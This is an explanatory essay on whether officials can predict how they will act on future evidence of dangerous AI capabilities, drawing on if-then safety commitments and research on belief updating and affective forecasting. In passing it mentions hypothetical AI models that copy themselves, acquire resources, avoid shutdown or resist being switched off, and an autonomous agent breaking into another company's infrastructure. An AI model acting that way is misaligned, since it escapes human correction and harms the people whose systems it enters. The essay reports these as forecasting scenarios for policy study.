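# Can officials forecast how they will respond to future evidence of dangerous AI capabilities?

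## What do officials have to predict?

In a conditional policy, a government or company states in advance what it will do if a given condition is met. Many policies on artificial intelligence (AI) now take this form. They are usually built from if-then commitments: if a model has capability X, then safeguard Y must be in place. X is a dangerous capability, something an AI model can do that could cause large-scale harm, such as breaking into well-defended computer systems. The threshold is the level of that capability at which the policy calls for action. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, counts twelve companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. Most of these frameworks include thresholds with matching safeguards.

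Anyone who writes such a policy also predicts that when the evidence comes, those in charge will believe it and do what the policy calls for. A response forecast is an official's prediction of what he or she will believe and do if certain evidence arrives. The officials who matter most are ministers, legislators and regulators, but company executives make the same kind of forecast and have made most AI commitments so far.

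### One commitment in detail

Holden Karnofsky, who helped the AI-testing nonprofit METR develop the idea in 2023, worked through an example in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. Few people know how to make a chemical or biological weapon, and very few of those want to. A model that could advise a user as well as a human expert could would make that knowledge available to anyone with access to the model.

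Karnofsky calls the capability that should prompt action a "tripwire", and his is fairly specific. It involves a person with a college education, no deep expertise, and perhaps $50,000 and six months to spend. A model reaches the tripwire if its advice would give this person a substantial chance, say above 10 percent, of producing and releasing a weapon that does catastrophic damage.

Under the "then" part, the company may offer the model only in ways that would reliably stop a determined user from getting such advice. It must also protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, well enough that a terrorist group would be highly unlikely to get them. If the company can't do both, it should not deploy or even store the model, which in practice probably means pausing development once warning signs appear.

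Karnofsky did not want to demand all this of every model from the start, because it is hard and expensive and would burden the developers of harmless models. In 2024 users could get nearly any model to comply with requests it was trained to refuse, a trick known as jailbreaking, and nobody had a reliable way to prevent it. Anyone with a model's weights could remove the refusals entirely.

Testing whether a model has reached the threshold is also hard, because the most direct experiment would involve making and releasing a weapon. Testers instead use laboratory tasks with a harmless organism, or biology exam questions. Because the exam is much easier than the real task, testers can be reassured when a model fails it but learn little when a model passes. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, therefore proposes "limit evals", the hardest tests that anyone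 could run in practice. One would have the model guide an amateur through a safe task as difficult as building the weapon. A model that passed might still lack the dangerous capability, but no remaining practical test could show this, and he thinks companies should then act on the strong possibility that the model has it.

### The case for deciding early

Policymakers face what Bengio and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma" because AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks comes slowly and is hard to assess. Acting too early may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed. An if-then commitment eases the dilemma by letting officials choose a safeguard now and impose its cost only if the evidence appears. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, adds that a law may come too late if lawmakers start work only after a model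 has crossed a threshold and then need another 24 months.

Conditional plans also have a political attraction. According to *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026), experts' estimates of when AI will reach various levels differ by orders of magnitude. People who disagree that much will not agree on what to do this year, but they might agree on what to do if a particular thing happens. In *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2024) asked researchers and policymakers to draw up a "blueprint" that maps conditions, such as a specific model capability or a demonstrated harm, to candidate policy responses. They argue that people can make progress on the right course of action even without consensus on how likely an outcome is. Karnofsky makes the same point about his own example. Those who expect the capability soon can expect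 real safeguards soon, while those who doubt it will ever come can expect little beyond some testing.

This agreement may be weaker than it looks. An official who doubts that dangerous capabilities will appear signs because she expects never to have to impose the safeguard. That expectation makes a conditional policy easy to adopt, but it also makes some of the response forecasts behind it careless, because she has had little reason to consider what she would do if a test found such capabilities. When the results arrive, she may find it easier to doubt the test than to impose the safeguard.

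In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) call the four milestones at the end of the 2024 statement, the last of which is the blueprint, "unworkably vague". They argue that everyone can agree with the milestones but nobody could say what accomplishing them would mean, and that existing reports arguably meet them already. They also worry that others will use calls like the statement's as an excuse for delay, as the tobacco and fossil fuel industries once used calls for more research. They would rather have governments start with "process regulation", meaning rules on how developers work, such as duties to register models and report risk assessments. They grant that thin evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone limits on what developers may do with their systems, but they consider it a reason to hurry with rules that produce evidence.

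This seems a fair reading of the 2024 statement, which lists categories of conditions but doesn't pair any condition with a response. A defender can reply that a blueprint can be specific even if the request for it was vague. Karnofsky's example includes a budget, a deadline and a probability, and his later sketch describes six candidate capabilities with ideas for testing each. The two programmes are also complementary, because the reporting duties that Casper and colleagues want would supply the evidence that a conditional policy depends on.

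But this reply is incomplete. Karnofsky's work is most precise about the "if" side, and his sketch deliberately leaves out enforcement. A well-defined threshold does not specify which agency would step in, under what legal power, or within how many weeks.

### Forecasts, plans and commitments

People often run together three things that an official might mean by "if a model can do that, we will restrict it".

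She might be making a forecast, which is true or false. She can make one about herself while hoping it turns out wrong. She might have a plan, such as a drafted order, a team or a list of people to call. Plans are good or bad, and she can freely drop one when she thinks of something better. Or she might have made a binding commitment, which she will either keep or break. This is a form of precommitment, which means restricting one's own later choices or making them harder to change. The most binding form is a trigger, a threshold that sets off the action when crossed, with no further decision.

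An official can have any of these without the others. A minister may sincerely expect to act but have no plan, and a ministry may keep a detailed plan that everyone there privately expects to ignore. Even an official who makes a binding commitment still has to predict whether she or her successors will repeal it, reinterpret it or use its escape clause, which lets decision-makers set the rule aside under stated conditions or by accepting a stated penalty.

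This confusion affected how readers understood Anthropic's policy of if-then commitments. The company, which makes the Claude models, published the policy in 2023 and replaced it in February 2026. Anthropic had regarded the policy as a first version, but many readers took it for a promise to pause development alone if necessary. Karnofsky, who worked at Anthropic when he wrote *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), said there that the company had always kept the right to revise the policy and had said so in the text, but he holds Anthropic responsible for the impression readers formed. Anthropic (2026) now describes its safety targets as public goals that it will grade itself on, rather than hard commitments.

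### Four steps from evidence to action

A response forecast such as "we would act" combines several judgements that can fail separately. If a model has crossed the threshold, an official still has to complete four steps for the promised response to follow.

1. Noticing the evidence. Someone must run the right test, draw the model's best performance out of it and report the result. A model that seems harmless may do far better with different prompts or extra tools. One that seems dangerous may only have memorised similar problems.
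2. Believing it. Before the event the official has a conditional belief: how likely she says the claim would be, supposing that some evidence were true. Afterwards she has an updated belief, how likely she thinks the claim is now that she has learned the evidence. Nothing guarantees that the two match.
3. Wanting to act. Safeguards cost money, delay useful products and may hand an advantage to a rival company or country. Those costs are abstract when the official signs the policy.
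4. Being able to act. She needs legal power, staff, and a safeguard that exists. Anthropic cites a finding by the research organisation RAND that the strongest level of security for model weights, the one meant to stop the most capable states, is "currently not possible".

Some numbers, purely for illustration, show how the steps combine. Let the chance of noticing be 0.9. Given that she notices, let the chance of believing be 0.7. Given that she believes, let the chance of wanting to act be 0.6, and given that she wants to, let the chance of being able to be 0.5. The chance of getting through all four is the product:

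0.9 × 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.189

That is about 0.19, even though each step alone looked at least as likely as not. Small errors also compound. An official who overrates each step by just 0.1 would multiply 1.0, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 and get about 0.34, nearly double the true figure. The calculation also shows which improvements would help most. Perfect testing would raise the result only from 0.19 to 0.21, while raising the chance of being able to act from 0.5 to 0.9 would raise it to 0.34.

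This arithmetic can mislead, because splitting an outcome into enough steps can make it look improbable. The product is right only if each probability is conditional on the earlier steps. An official who has noticed and believed alarming evidence is probably more willing to act than the average official, so multiplying the averages would give too low an answer. People can also act without completing every step. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies strengthened their safeguards because they could not rule out that further testing would show a model over the threshold. They acted without the belief that the chain requires. A true trigger would also skip the believing and wanting steps, at least on paper.

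Later steps can also affect earlier ones. According to Karnofsky in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic's staff knew that declaring one of the higher thresholds crossed would commit the company to a damaging unilateral pause or slowdown. He felt enormous pressure to conclude that the models lacked the capabilities in question, though he does not think the company made any unreasonable calls. The action a finding would require can influence whether an official accepts it. Forecasters will miss this if they treat belief as a purely scientific matter, settled before the politics begin.

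### Being wrong about the world and being wrong about oneself

Officials can be wrong about whether or when the condition will be met, and about what they will do once it is. Forecasters have made clear errors about the timing of AI progress. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) notes that AI systems became good enough to win the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students, more than a decade earlier than forecasters predicted in 2021.

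A conditional policy depends on how officials respond to evidence, so it can work even if they are wrong about when the evidence will arrive. Suppose a regulator in 2024 expects a capability threshold to be crossed in 2035. If it is crossed in 2026 and she does what she said she would, the policy still works. It fails if a regulator in another country predicts the date correctly but commissions another study when the results arrive, instead of taking the action he had committed to.

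Timing errors can still do harm indirectly. If a threshold is crossed nine years earlier than expected, the safeguard may not have been built or the law written, which lowers the chance of being able to act. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* says that if-then commitments only "partially" escape the reliance on prediction. And if the condition is never met, nobody learns anything about the response, so a company or government that has never broken a commitment may never have had to act on one.

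### What would count as evidence

Researchers could test officials' foresight directly by asking them, before a test result arrives, how likely they would think a claim to be if they saw that result, and what they would do about it. When the result came in, the researchers would record what the officials believed and did. If the forecasts were good, about 80 percent of the officials who gave themselves an 80 percent chance of acting would have acted. Errors in both directions would be tolerable, since a committee might average them out, but it would be worse if officials mostly promised more than they delivered, because the whole committee would share that error.

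A mismatch is not necessarily a failure, however. The official may have since learned that the danger is smaller than it seemed or that the promised safeguard does not work. Learning something new about the risk should count differently from learning that acting is unpopular.

Hardly anyone has run tests like this on officials and AI. Schiff and Schiff (2024), in *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important*, tested how US state legislators react to different ways of presenting AI and found that stories were as persuasive as expert information. This finding is relevant to the believing step and a little worrying for policies that depend on a technical test result, but the study did not test how well legislators could predict their own reactions.

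The closest thing to a baseline is the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), which surveyed 111 current and former US national security practitioners. Sixty-one percent put the probability of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above their own limit for continuing to push for American leadership in AI. Among the 42 who answered the cybersecurity questions, 93 percent favoured mandatory regulation. The institute observes that this anonymous consensus has not led to broad public calls for regulation. Serving officials often cannot speak freely, so the lack of public calls does not necessarily show a gap between wanting to act and acting. The published results also do not compare what respondents said they would do with what they later did.

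*What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026) describes a survey of a group that is hard to study. Bridget Williams of the Forecasting Research Institute, a partner in the survey, says that her organisation had found the group very difficult to reach in the past. The survey ran from April 30 to July 15, 2026, and closed just before an autonomous AI agent broke into another company's infrastructure. Mariami Tkeshelashvili, the survey's lead author, is sure that this and similar incidents would have influenced the results. This is a forecast of how officials respond to evidence, and asking the same 111 people the same questions again would test it.

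## Do beliefs change as people expected once the evidence is real?

Suppose a regulator says in January that if a certain test came out badly, she would think it 60 percent likely that the model is dangerous. In June the test comes out badly. Probability theory has a standard answer to what she should now believe, and it is 60 percent. If she has learned B and nothing else relevant, her updated belief in A should equal her earlier conditional belief in A given B:

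Pr₂(A) = Pr₁(A | B)

Pr₁ stands for her probabilities in January and Pr₂ for those in June. Philosophers call this rule conditionalization. It applies as long as she gave B some chance of being true beforehand.

A 20-card deck used in *Updating* (Zhao, Crupi and colleagues, 2012) illustrates the rule. It has 9 green dogs, 2 green ducks, 1 yellow dog and 8 yellow ducks. Ten cards show a dog, so the chance of drawing a dog is 0.50. Nine of the 11 green cards show a dog, so the chance of a dog given green is 0.82. Someone who draws a card and sees only that it is green should put the chance of a dog at 0.82. She should give the same answer if asked, before seeing the card, to suppose that it is green, because the deck is the same either way.

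The rule follows from some plausible axioms about how beliefs should change, and a betting argument also supports it. Suppose the regulator's belief in A conditional on B is 43 percent, but she will move to 60 percent when she learns B, and a bookmaker knows this. At the outset, he buys from her, for $43, a ticket that pays $100 if A is true, and they agree to cancel the sale if B turns out false. If B turns out true, she values the ticket at $60, so he sells it back to her at that price, and she has lost $17 whether or not A is true. To make her lose money if B is false too, he also makes a side bet with her on B at the outset, at odds she considers fair. She loses a few dollars on that bet if B is false and wins less than $17 if B is true, so she loses money overall in either case.

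The argument works only if the bookmaker knows in advance how the regulator will change her mind, and some philosophers reject the rule. The rule also applies only if she becomes certain of the evidence and learns nothing else. A testing team's report rarely makes anything certain, and by June she will have heard plenty of other news. Psychologists can avoid these problems in a laboratory, where they control what people learn.

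### Cards and an old election

Zhao and colleagues ran their first two experiments with 40 Princeton undergraduates each. An experimenter showed each student a deck of 20 cards, at about half a second per card, which is too fast to count. The student then shuffled the deck and drew one card face down. For half the students, the experimenter uncovered either the card's colour or its animal and asked how likely a particular animal or colour was on the hidden half. The other students saw neither half and answered the same questions by supposing the evidence. For example, they were asked to suppose that the card was green and say how likely it was to show a dog.

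The students who learned were more accurate than those who supposed, although under conditionalization the two groups should have given about the same answers. In the first experiment, the learners missed the true probability by an average of 9 percentage points and the supposers by 16. In the second, the learners missed by 13 points and the supposers by 21. The researchers paired each supposer with a learner who got the same questions, and the learner did better in 16 of the 20 pairs in each experiment.

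In the first experiment, the supposers' answers were further from 50 percent than the learners' answers. In the second, which used more lopsided decks, they were closer to it. The supposers' answers seem to have followed the makeup of the decks less closely, which made them too bold in the first experiment and too cautious in the second.

The third experiment was less like a game and asked students which US states Bill Clinton won in the 1992 presidential election. It used 20 swing states and three groups of 20 students. One group watched the experimenter look up whether Clinton had won or lost one state, then estimated the chance that he had the same result in a second state. Another group made the same estimate after only supposing the first result. A control group estimated the second result with no information about any other state.

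On average, the learners put the chance that two states had gone the same way at 64 percent, the supposers at 53 percent and the control group at 51 percent. The last two figures are not statistically distinguishable, so supposing the first result had almost no effect. The actual share of pairs that went the same way was 60 percent. The learners were also better at telling pairs apart. They gave 72 percent on average when the two states had gone the same way and 50 percent when they had not, while the supposers gave 55 and 48 percent. On a scoring rule that penalizes squared error, so that lower is better, the learners scored 0.18 and the supposers 0.25, the same as someone who answered 50 percent every time.

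Zhao and colleagues suggest that people who were only supposing the first result could not imagine what it would be like to really believe it. Zhao and colleagues ask readers to predict what else they would believe after hearing that lions were roaming the neighbourhood.

The groups were small, and the students, who were about 20 years old, would have been babies or not yet born in 1992. No participant gave both a conditional belief and an updated one, so the experiments do not show how far any individual missed her own forecast. Watching someone look up a real result may just make people concentrate harder, but this would apply to officials too, since a real test result will get more of their attention than a line in a planning document.

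### Imagined evidence counts for less

*Contingent Belief Updating* (Aina, Amelio and Brütt, 2024) investigates what goes wrong. Participants know the mix of blue and orange balls in each of two bags. A computer picks one bag by a virtual coin flip and draws a ball from it, and the participant estimates how likely it is that the ball came from each bag. The correct answer can be calculated, so the researchers could measure every error exactly.

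The researchers recruited adults in the United Kingdom online, paid a bonus for accuracy, and kept the 450 who passed a check on the instructions. A third of these saw the ball and then gave an estimate. Another third gave two estimates before seeing the ball, one in case it was blue and one in case it was orange, much as an official might write a plan for each possible test result. The rest gave one estimate before seeing the ball, for a colour the computer chose at random.

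People who saw the ball missed the correct answer by 7.2 percentage points on average. Considering both colours in advance increased this error by 2.4 points, or a third, while considering a single imagined colour increased it by 4.0 points, or more than half.

The researchers measured how strongly people responded to the evidence. Let λ be how many times more likely one bag is to produce the drawn colour than the other. When both bags are equally likely at the start, the correct odds after the draw are λ. The researchers fitted people's answers to λ raised to a power α, which is 1 for a person who follows the rule and lower for a person who reacts too weakly. People who saw the ball had an estimated α of 0.76, so even real evidence moved them too little. The estimate was 0.70 for people who considered both colours, which was not reliably different, and 0.63 for people who imagined only one,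 which was reliably lower than for those who saw the ball.

Imagining the evidence distorted people's answers more when the evidence was strong. This is a problem for AI policy because thresholds are supposed to rest on strong evidence. Imagining also made people's answers less consistent. In 14 percent of the cases the researchers could check, people who imagined one colour gave answers implying that both colours pointed to the same bag, which is impossible. Among people who saw the ball, the rate was 6 percent.

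Some of the bags were symmetric, so a blue ball was as informative about one bag as an orange ball was about the other. With these bags, people who considered both colours did about as well as people who saw the ball. Comparing the two cases apparently made up for having to imagine them. People who imagined only one colour still did 4.5 points worse.

The advantage of comparing disappeared when the bags were asymmetric. In one round, 30 percent of the balls in the first bag were blue, compared with 95 percent in the second. A blue ball was about three times as likely to come from the second bag as from the first, but an orange ball was 14 times as likely to come from the first. Some participants treated such bags as if they were symmetric, and their errors grew as the bags became more asymmetric.

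Tests for dangerous capabilities are often asymmetric, with one result more informative than the other. Karnofsky's biology exam, for example, is more informative when a model fails it. Comparing the two results while planning for both probably helps officials least with tests like these.

Before running the experiment, Aina and colleagues asked 38 academic economists whether considering both colours in advance would make people more or less accurate than seeing the ball. Sixty-one percent expected no difference and 37 percent expected an improvement. Only one economist correctly expected people to do worse, which suggests that even expert intuition is a poor guide to how well people anticipate their own beliefs.

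### A threshold at 50 percent

Suppose an official thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a model has a dangerous capability, and her policy requires her to act if her estimate reaches 50 percent. A test result is six times as likely if the model has the capability as it is if the model doesn't. She should expect that result to raise her estimate to 60 percent, which would require her to act.

A probability of 20 percent means odds of 1 to 4. Multiplying by six gives odds of 6 to 4, or 60 percent, so she should expect to act. But if she treats the imagined result as only three times as likely, she gets odds of 3 to 4, or 43 percent. She then predicts that the result would leave her below the threshold, and she may not prepare for it.

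When participants in the experiment imagined a single colour, they did something close to treating a sixfold difference as a threefold one. The table applies the measured values of α to the official's problem. It is only an illustration, because the experiment used balls and always started from even odds.

| How she weighs the result | Effective ratio | Belief that the danger is real |
|---|---|---|
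| Correctly | 6.0 | 60% |
| Like people who saw the ball (α = 0.76) | 3.9 | 49% |
| Like people who considered both colours (α = 0.70) | 3.5 | 47% |
| Like people who imagined one colour (α = 0.63) | 3.1 | 44% |

She would reach 60 percent, rather than the 43 percent she forecast, if she reasoned perfectly once the result was real. If she instead reacted like an ordinary participant who saw the ball, she would end up near 49 percent, only five or six points above her forecast. That is still just below the threshold, so she would be right that she wouldn't act, even though she should have.

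The same error can affect how officials write the threshold. To go from 20 to 50 percent confident that the danger is real, the official in the example needs a result that is four times as likely if the danger is real as if it isn't. If she discounts imagined results as she did there, she will think she needs one that is nearly ten times as likely. She might then write a policy that demands far stronger evidence than her own standard requires.

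An official who makes this mistake will be more alarmed by the evidence than she predicted. This is the opposite of the worry that officials promise more than they deliver. But it applies only to her beliefs, and she may still be unwilling to accept the downsides of acting.

### Forecasters who said what would move them

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together people who think about AI for a living and superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate predictions. Of the 22 participants, 11 were sceptical of the danger from AI, including nine superforecasters, and 11 were worried about it. They spent eight weeks arguing and looking for findings that would change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports that the median sceptic's estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a permanent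 collapse by 2100 went from 0.1 to 0.12 percent, while the median worried participant's fell from 25 to 20 percent.

One of the most informative questions was about a threshold like those used in if-then commitments. Participants considered what they would believe if, by the end of 2030, an evaluation group such as METR concluded that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. The median sceptic expected their risk estimate to rise tenfold, from 0.1 to 1 percent, but saw only a 1 percent chance of such a finding.

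Someone who starts with a very low probability must consider a large increase unlikely. Under conditionalization, a person's current belief is the average of the beliefs they might hold later, weighted by how likely each is. A sceptic at 0.1 percent therefore cannot consistently expect more than a 10 percent chance of ever reaching 1 percent.

The worried group's answers show how unstable a conditional belief can be. Participants considered "escalating warning shots", two separate events in which AI killed large and growing numbers of people by 2030. The group's median estimate of the chance of catastrophe, given these events, was 37 percent when they were advised to spend about ten minutes on the question, and 17 percent in a longer exercise of about an hour. Their estimate if the events did not happen was about 23 percent both times. So the disasters raised their estimate of the risk in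 the shorter exercise but lowered it in the longer one. The wording may have differed slightly between the two versions, and a median of 11 people can change a lot by chance, but a policymaker who had asked only once would not have known that the other version gave the opposite answer.

Deadly AI accidents could reasonably lead someone to raise or lower her estimate of the risk. They would be evidence that AI is dangerous, but they might also frighten governments into controlling it. If she considers the second effect, her conditional belief includes a forecast of how officials will respond. Some participants reasoned this way. Of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates during the project, three cited the response to AI risk from policymakers and the public.

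People can also interpret the same condition differently. If a question asks about an AI that resists being shut down, a worried participant may picture one that defies a powerful government, while a sceptic may picture harmless behaviour that technically meets the condition. Rosenberg and colleagues offer this as one reason why the two groups' conditional forecasts continued to differ. Official policies have the same weakness, because two ministers can agree on what they would do "if a model resists shutdown" while picturing very different events.

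Both groups said they would learn most if people like themselves changed their minds. The sceptics named superforecasters, and the worried participants named AI safety researchers. An official may similarly wait to see what her colleagues make of a test result before deciding what to think. The project ended with its near-term questions open until 2030, so it did not test whether participants would change their beliefs as they had said.

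### When the condition came true early

The Forecasting Research Institute's next study, *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, came closer to such a test. It asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters to estimate the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert estimate was 0.3 percent, or 1.5 percent if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test about fixing failed experiments. Most participants expected AI to reach that level after 2030. Within months of the survey, the institute and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio found that OpenAI's model o3 had already reached it. According to METR (2026), o3 beat 94 percent of virology experts on questions in their own specialties.

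Experts who learned this and nothing else should have updated to the figure they had given for that case. The Forecasting Research Institute reported no second survey of the same people, so nobody knows whether they did.

After o3's result, the institute asked 77 people, a mix of superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists, about much the same risk. Their median was 0.3 percent again. If the first panel's conditional estimate had predicted such people's beliefs well, the new median should have been much closer to 1.5 percent, especially since the new question also counted outbreaks that did $1 trillion in damage. But this was a different panel, and its members may not have known about o3's result or may have expected better safeguards. The experts in the first study had said that safeguards could remove most of the added risk. Still, this rough comparison is weak evidence that experts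 respond to a real result less than they predicted, while the card and ball experiments point to a stronger response.

The institute surveyed these 77 people because of a trial then under way. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to work on tasks that model making a virus. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use leading AI models. In the AI group, 5.2 percent completed the three core tasks, compared with 6.6 percent of the internet group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The trial could not rule out a modest benefit from AI, and the AI group tended to get further through the steps.

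Most forecasters had expected more. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports a median prediction of 27 percent for the AI group. Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again, now knowing the result. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the risk of an outbreak, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median risk estimate fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent.

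This seems to be the closest anyone has come to checking conditional beliefs about AI risk against later ones. The institute had asked respondents beforehand how different trial results would change their estimates, so each person's forecast should be comparable with their later estimate. But Parry and colleagues published only how the group's estimates changed, and a stable median can hide many individual errors in opposite directions. The forecasters had also seen one another's estimates by the second round, which violates the condition that they learn nothing relevant apart from the trial results.

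Academics who run a joint experiment with a rival are in a similar position, since they try to settle in advance which results would change whose mind. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed such scholars. About 34 percent reported that beliefs had changed afterwards, 24 percent reported that they had not, and 41 percent said it was complicated.

### From students to officials

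Officials are older than the Princeton undergraduates in these studies and know more about their subject than the online volunteers knew about bags of balls, but there is little reason to think that intelligence alone would protect them from the same problem. Aina and colleagues gave their participants a short test of whether they stop to question an intuitive answer. Those who did well were more accurate in every group, but there was no reliable sign that imagining the evidence reduced their accuracy less. Expertise is not an obvious remedy either. In the institute's survey, the virologists made the worst predictions of the laboratory trial, with a median of 40 percent for the AI group, while the superforecasters predicted 16 percent. However, the survey included only 17 virologists, and predicting a trial is a different skill from predicting one's own beliefs.

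Familiarity might help more. Aina and colleagues acknowledge that their abstract task may have made the evidence harder to imagine than it would be in a concrete case. A minister who has spent a day with her staff working through a simulated cyberattack should have a better idea of what a bad test result would mean to her. With practice over the experiment's ten rounds, errors fell slightly among people who considered both colours and rose slightly among those who imagined only one.

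The volunteers in the experiment could see that a ball was blue and knew how many blue balls each bag held. Officials don't know exactly how much likelier a test result is if a model is dangerous than if it is not. Experts struggle with this too. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), human experts gave more weight to extreme outcomes in their risk estimates as the AI capabilities in question moved beyond anything yet observed. Even if an official imagines a test result perfectly, her conditional belief may therefore be wrong because she has misjudged the test.

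The volunteers also had no reason to hope for one colour over the other, whereas an official may hope to avoid a finding with unwelcome consequences. Separate research covers how policymakers treat unwelcome studies. An official who cannot fully imagine a result will underestimate how much it will convince her, but her wish to avoid its consequences will make her resist it when it comes, so the two errors would tend to offset each other. If they happened to cancel out while the required safeguards were cheap, her forecasts would look accurate then but fail once the safeguards became expensive.

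## Do people feel and choose under pressure as they said they would?

An official who believes a bad test result is accurate may still not want to do what her policy requires. When she signed the policy, she had to guess how such a result would make her feel and what she would then prefer. Predicting one's future feelings is called affective forecasting. A regulator does this when she predicts that a bad result will alarm her and that she will stay alarmed until the safeguard is in place.

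She is probably right that the news will be unpleasant. *Affective forecasting* (2025), a research review from the Happier Lives Institute, reports that people predict very accurately whether an event will feel good or bad. They are worse at predicting how strong the feeling will be and how long it will last. They usually overestimate both, a tendency psychologists call the impact bias.

### Life after a bad outcome

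The best-known evidence comes from a study of academic tenure, which makes a professor's job permanent. In *Immune Neglect*, Gilbert, Pinel and colleagues (1998) asked 33 assistant professors at the University of Texas at Austin to predict how happy they would be, on a 1-to-7 scale, at various times after getting tenure or being refused it. They also asked 67 people who had been granted or refused tenure in the previous ten years how happy they were.

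The assistant professors expected their happiness to average 5.9 over the first five years if they got tenure and 3.4 if they did not. Among people who had received a decision within the past five years, those who got tenure reported 5.2 and those who did not reported 4.7. The gap was about half a point, rather than the roughly 2.5 points predicted. The predictions for years six to ten were roughly right.

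Only seven people in the study had been refused tenure in the past five years, so the 4.7 is very uncertain. The study also compared the forecasters with a different group of people. As Gilbert and colleagues point out, those who most dreaded a refusal may have worked hardest to avoid one, so the people who were refused may never have cared much.

They therefore ran another study in which the same people predicted and then reported their happiness. In 1994 they questioned 57 voters leaving a polling station in the Texas governor's race, and a month later they reached 25 of them by phone. Supporters of Ann Richards had predicted that their happiness would be 4.1 a month after a defeat. She lost to George W. Bush, and her supporters reported 5.3, slightly above the 5.0 they had given on election day.

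Gilbert and colleagues attribute much of this error to people not foreseeing that they will explain away bad news and find merits in what they are stuck with. Richards's supporters expected their opinion of Bush to stay the same if he won. Within a month of his win, before he had taken office, their average rating of how good a governor he would be had risen from 2.9 to 3.6.

If this explanation is right, people should misjudge their reactions to bad events more than to good ones, because they don't need to cope with good ones. The results roughly fit this prediction. Students without a partner correctly predicted how happy a new relationship would make them, while students who had never been through a breakup expected one to hurt far more than it seemed to hurt those who had. But Gilbert and colleagues acknowledge that people may see a loss as a bigger event than an equivalent gain.

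A second proposed cause is focalism, which means concentrating on one future event and forgetting what else will be going on. For example, football fans imagining how they will feel after a big game may leave out their work deadlines (Wilson and Gilbert, 2005). *Accuracy and artifact* (Levine, Lench and colleagues, 2012) describes an earlier study in which college fans overestimated how much a game's result would affect their happiness, partly because they overestimated how much they would think about it. The error shrank, but did not disappear, when the researchers first had fans consider what else they would be doing that week.

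Both causes could affect a response forecast about AI. An official who imagines learning that a model can break into well-defended computer systems will probably imagine little else. When the result comes, she will also have a budget to finish and an unrelated scandal to deal with. She may find reasons to think the danger is manageable, much as Richards's supporters warmed to Bush. If the model is already on sale and nothing terrible has happened, that may reassure her. She would then have overestimated how long her alarm would last and how hard she would push for the safeguard.

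Some evidence is also easier to explain away. In one of Gilbert and colleagues' experiments, students learned that either a computer program or a team of skilled clinicians had given them the worst of three personality types. The program's result is easier to dismiss, but people who predicted their reactions did not take this into account. Officials may likewise fail to foresee how much flaws in a capability test will reassure them.

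The impact bias could also lead an official to underestimate her willingness to act, because acting has unpleasant consequences too. She may dread a furious company, hostile headlines or a reprimand from the prime minister, but if she is like the assistant professors, she will recover from these sooner than she expects. The bias can therefore make her overestimate or underestimate her willingness to act, depending on whether she mainly pictures the danger or the backlash from stopping it.

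### The dispute over question wording

Levine and colleagues believe that the usual study method makes people look worse at predicting their feelings than they are. Researchers typically ask people to imagine an event, such as an election defeat, and say how happy they will be "in general" afterwards. After the event, they ask how happy people are in general, without mentioning the event. People who have just imagined the defeat may take the first question to be about their feelings towards it, in which case the researchers are comparing answers to two different questions.

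Levine and colleagues surveyed students before and after the 2008 US presidential election and analysed the answers of 394 who preferred either Barack Obama or John McCain. Three weeks before the vote, the researchers asked half of these students how happy they would feel in general if Obama won, and the other half how happy they would feel about his winning. The wording made no difference to the predictions.

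Which question students were asked after the election made a large difference. Students asked how happy they felt in general gave much less extreme answers than predicted, which is the usual impact bias. Those asked how they felt about Obama's victory gave answers close to the predictions. McCain's supporters were about as unhappy as predicted, and Obama's were slightly happier than predicted. The correlation between predicted and reported happiness was 0.30 for the general question and 0.89 for the specific one.

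In a follow-up with other students, at least three-quarters of those asked the general question said they had taken it to be about the election result. To make the question clearer, the researchers then asked some students before an exam how they would feel about a disappointing grade and whether it would affect their overall mood, before asking how happy they would be in general. Among students who got a lower grade than they expected, predicted and reported happiness differed by 0.6 points on a nine-point scale for those asked the extra questions, compared with 1.9 points for those asked only the general question.

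Levine and colleagues also combined 84 earlier studies with a total of 9,870 participants. They measured the overestimate in standard deviations, where 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. The overestimate was 0.80 when researchers asked about feelings in general after a delay, 0.37 when they asked about the event itself after a delay, and about zero when they asked about the event immediately after it happened.

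Wilson and Gilbert replied in *The impact bias is alive and well* (2013) that the analysis left out many studies that contradicted its conclusion, misclassified others, included experiments designed to reduce the bias, and miscoded some results. They also thought the new experiments could be explained in other ways. Their corrections raised the 0.37 to 0.53 and the figure for immediate questions from zero to 0.50, or 0.35 without the most disputed studies. Each of these categories contained only seven studies, so a few coding decisions could change the result.

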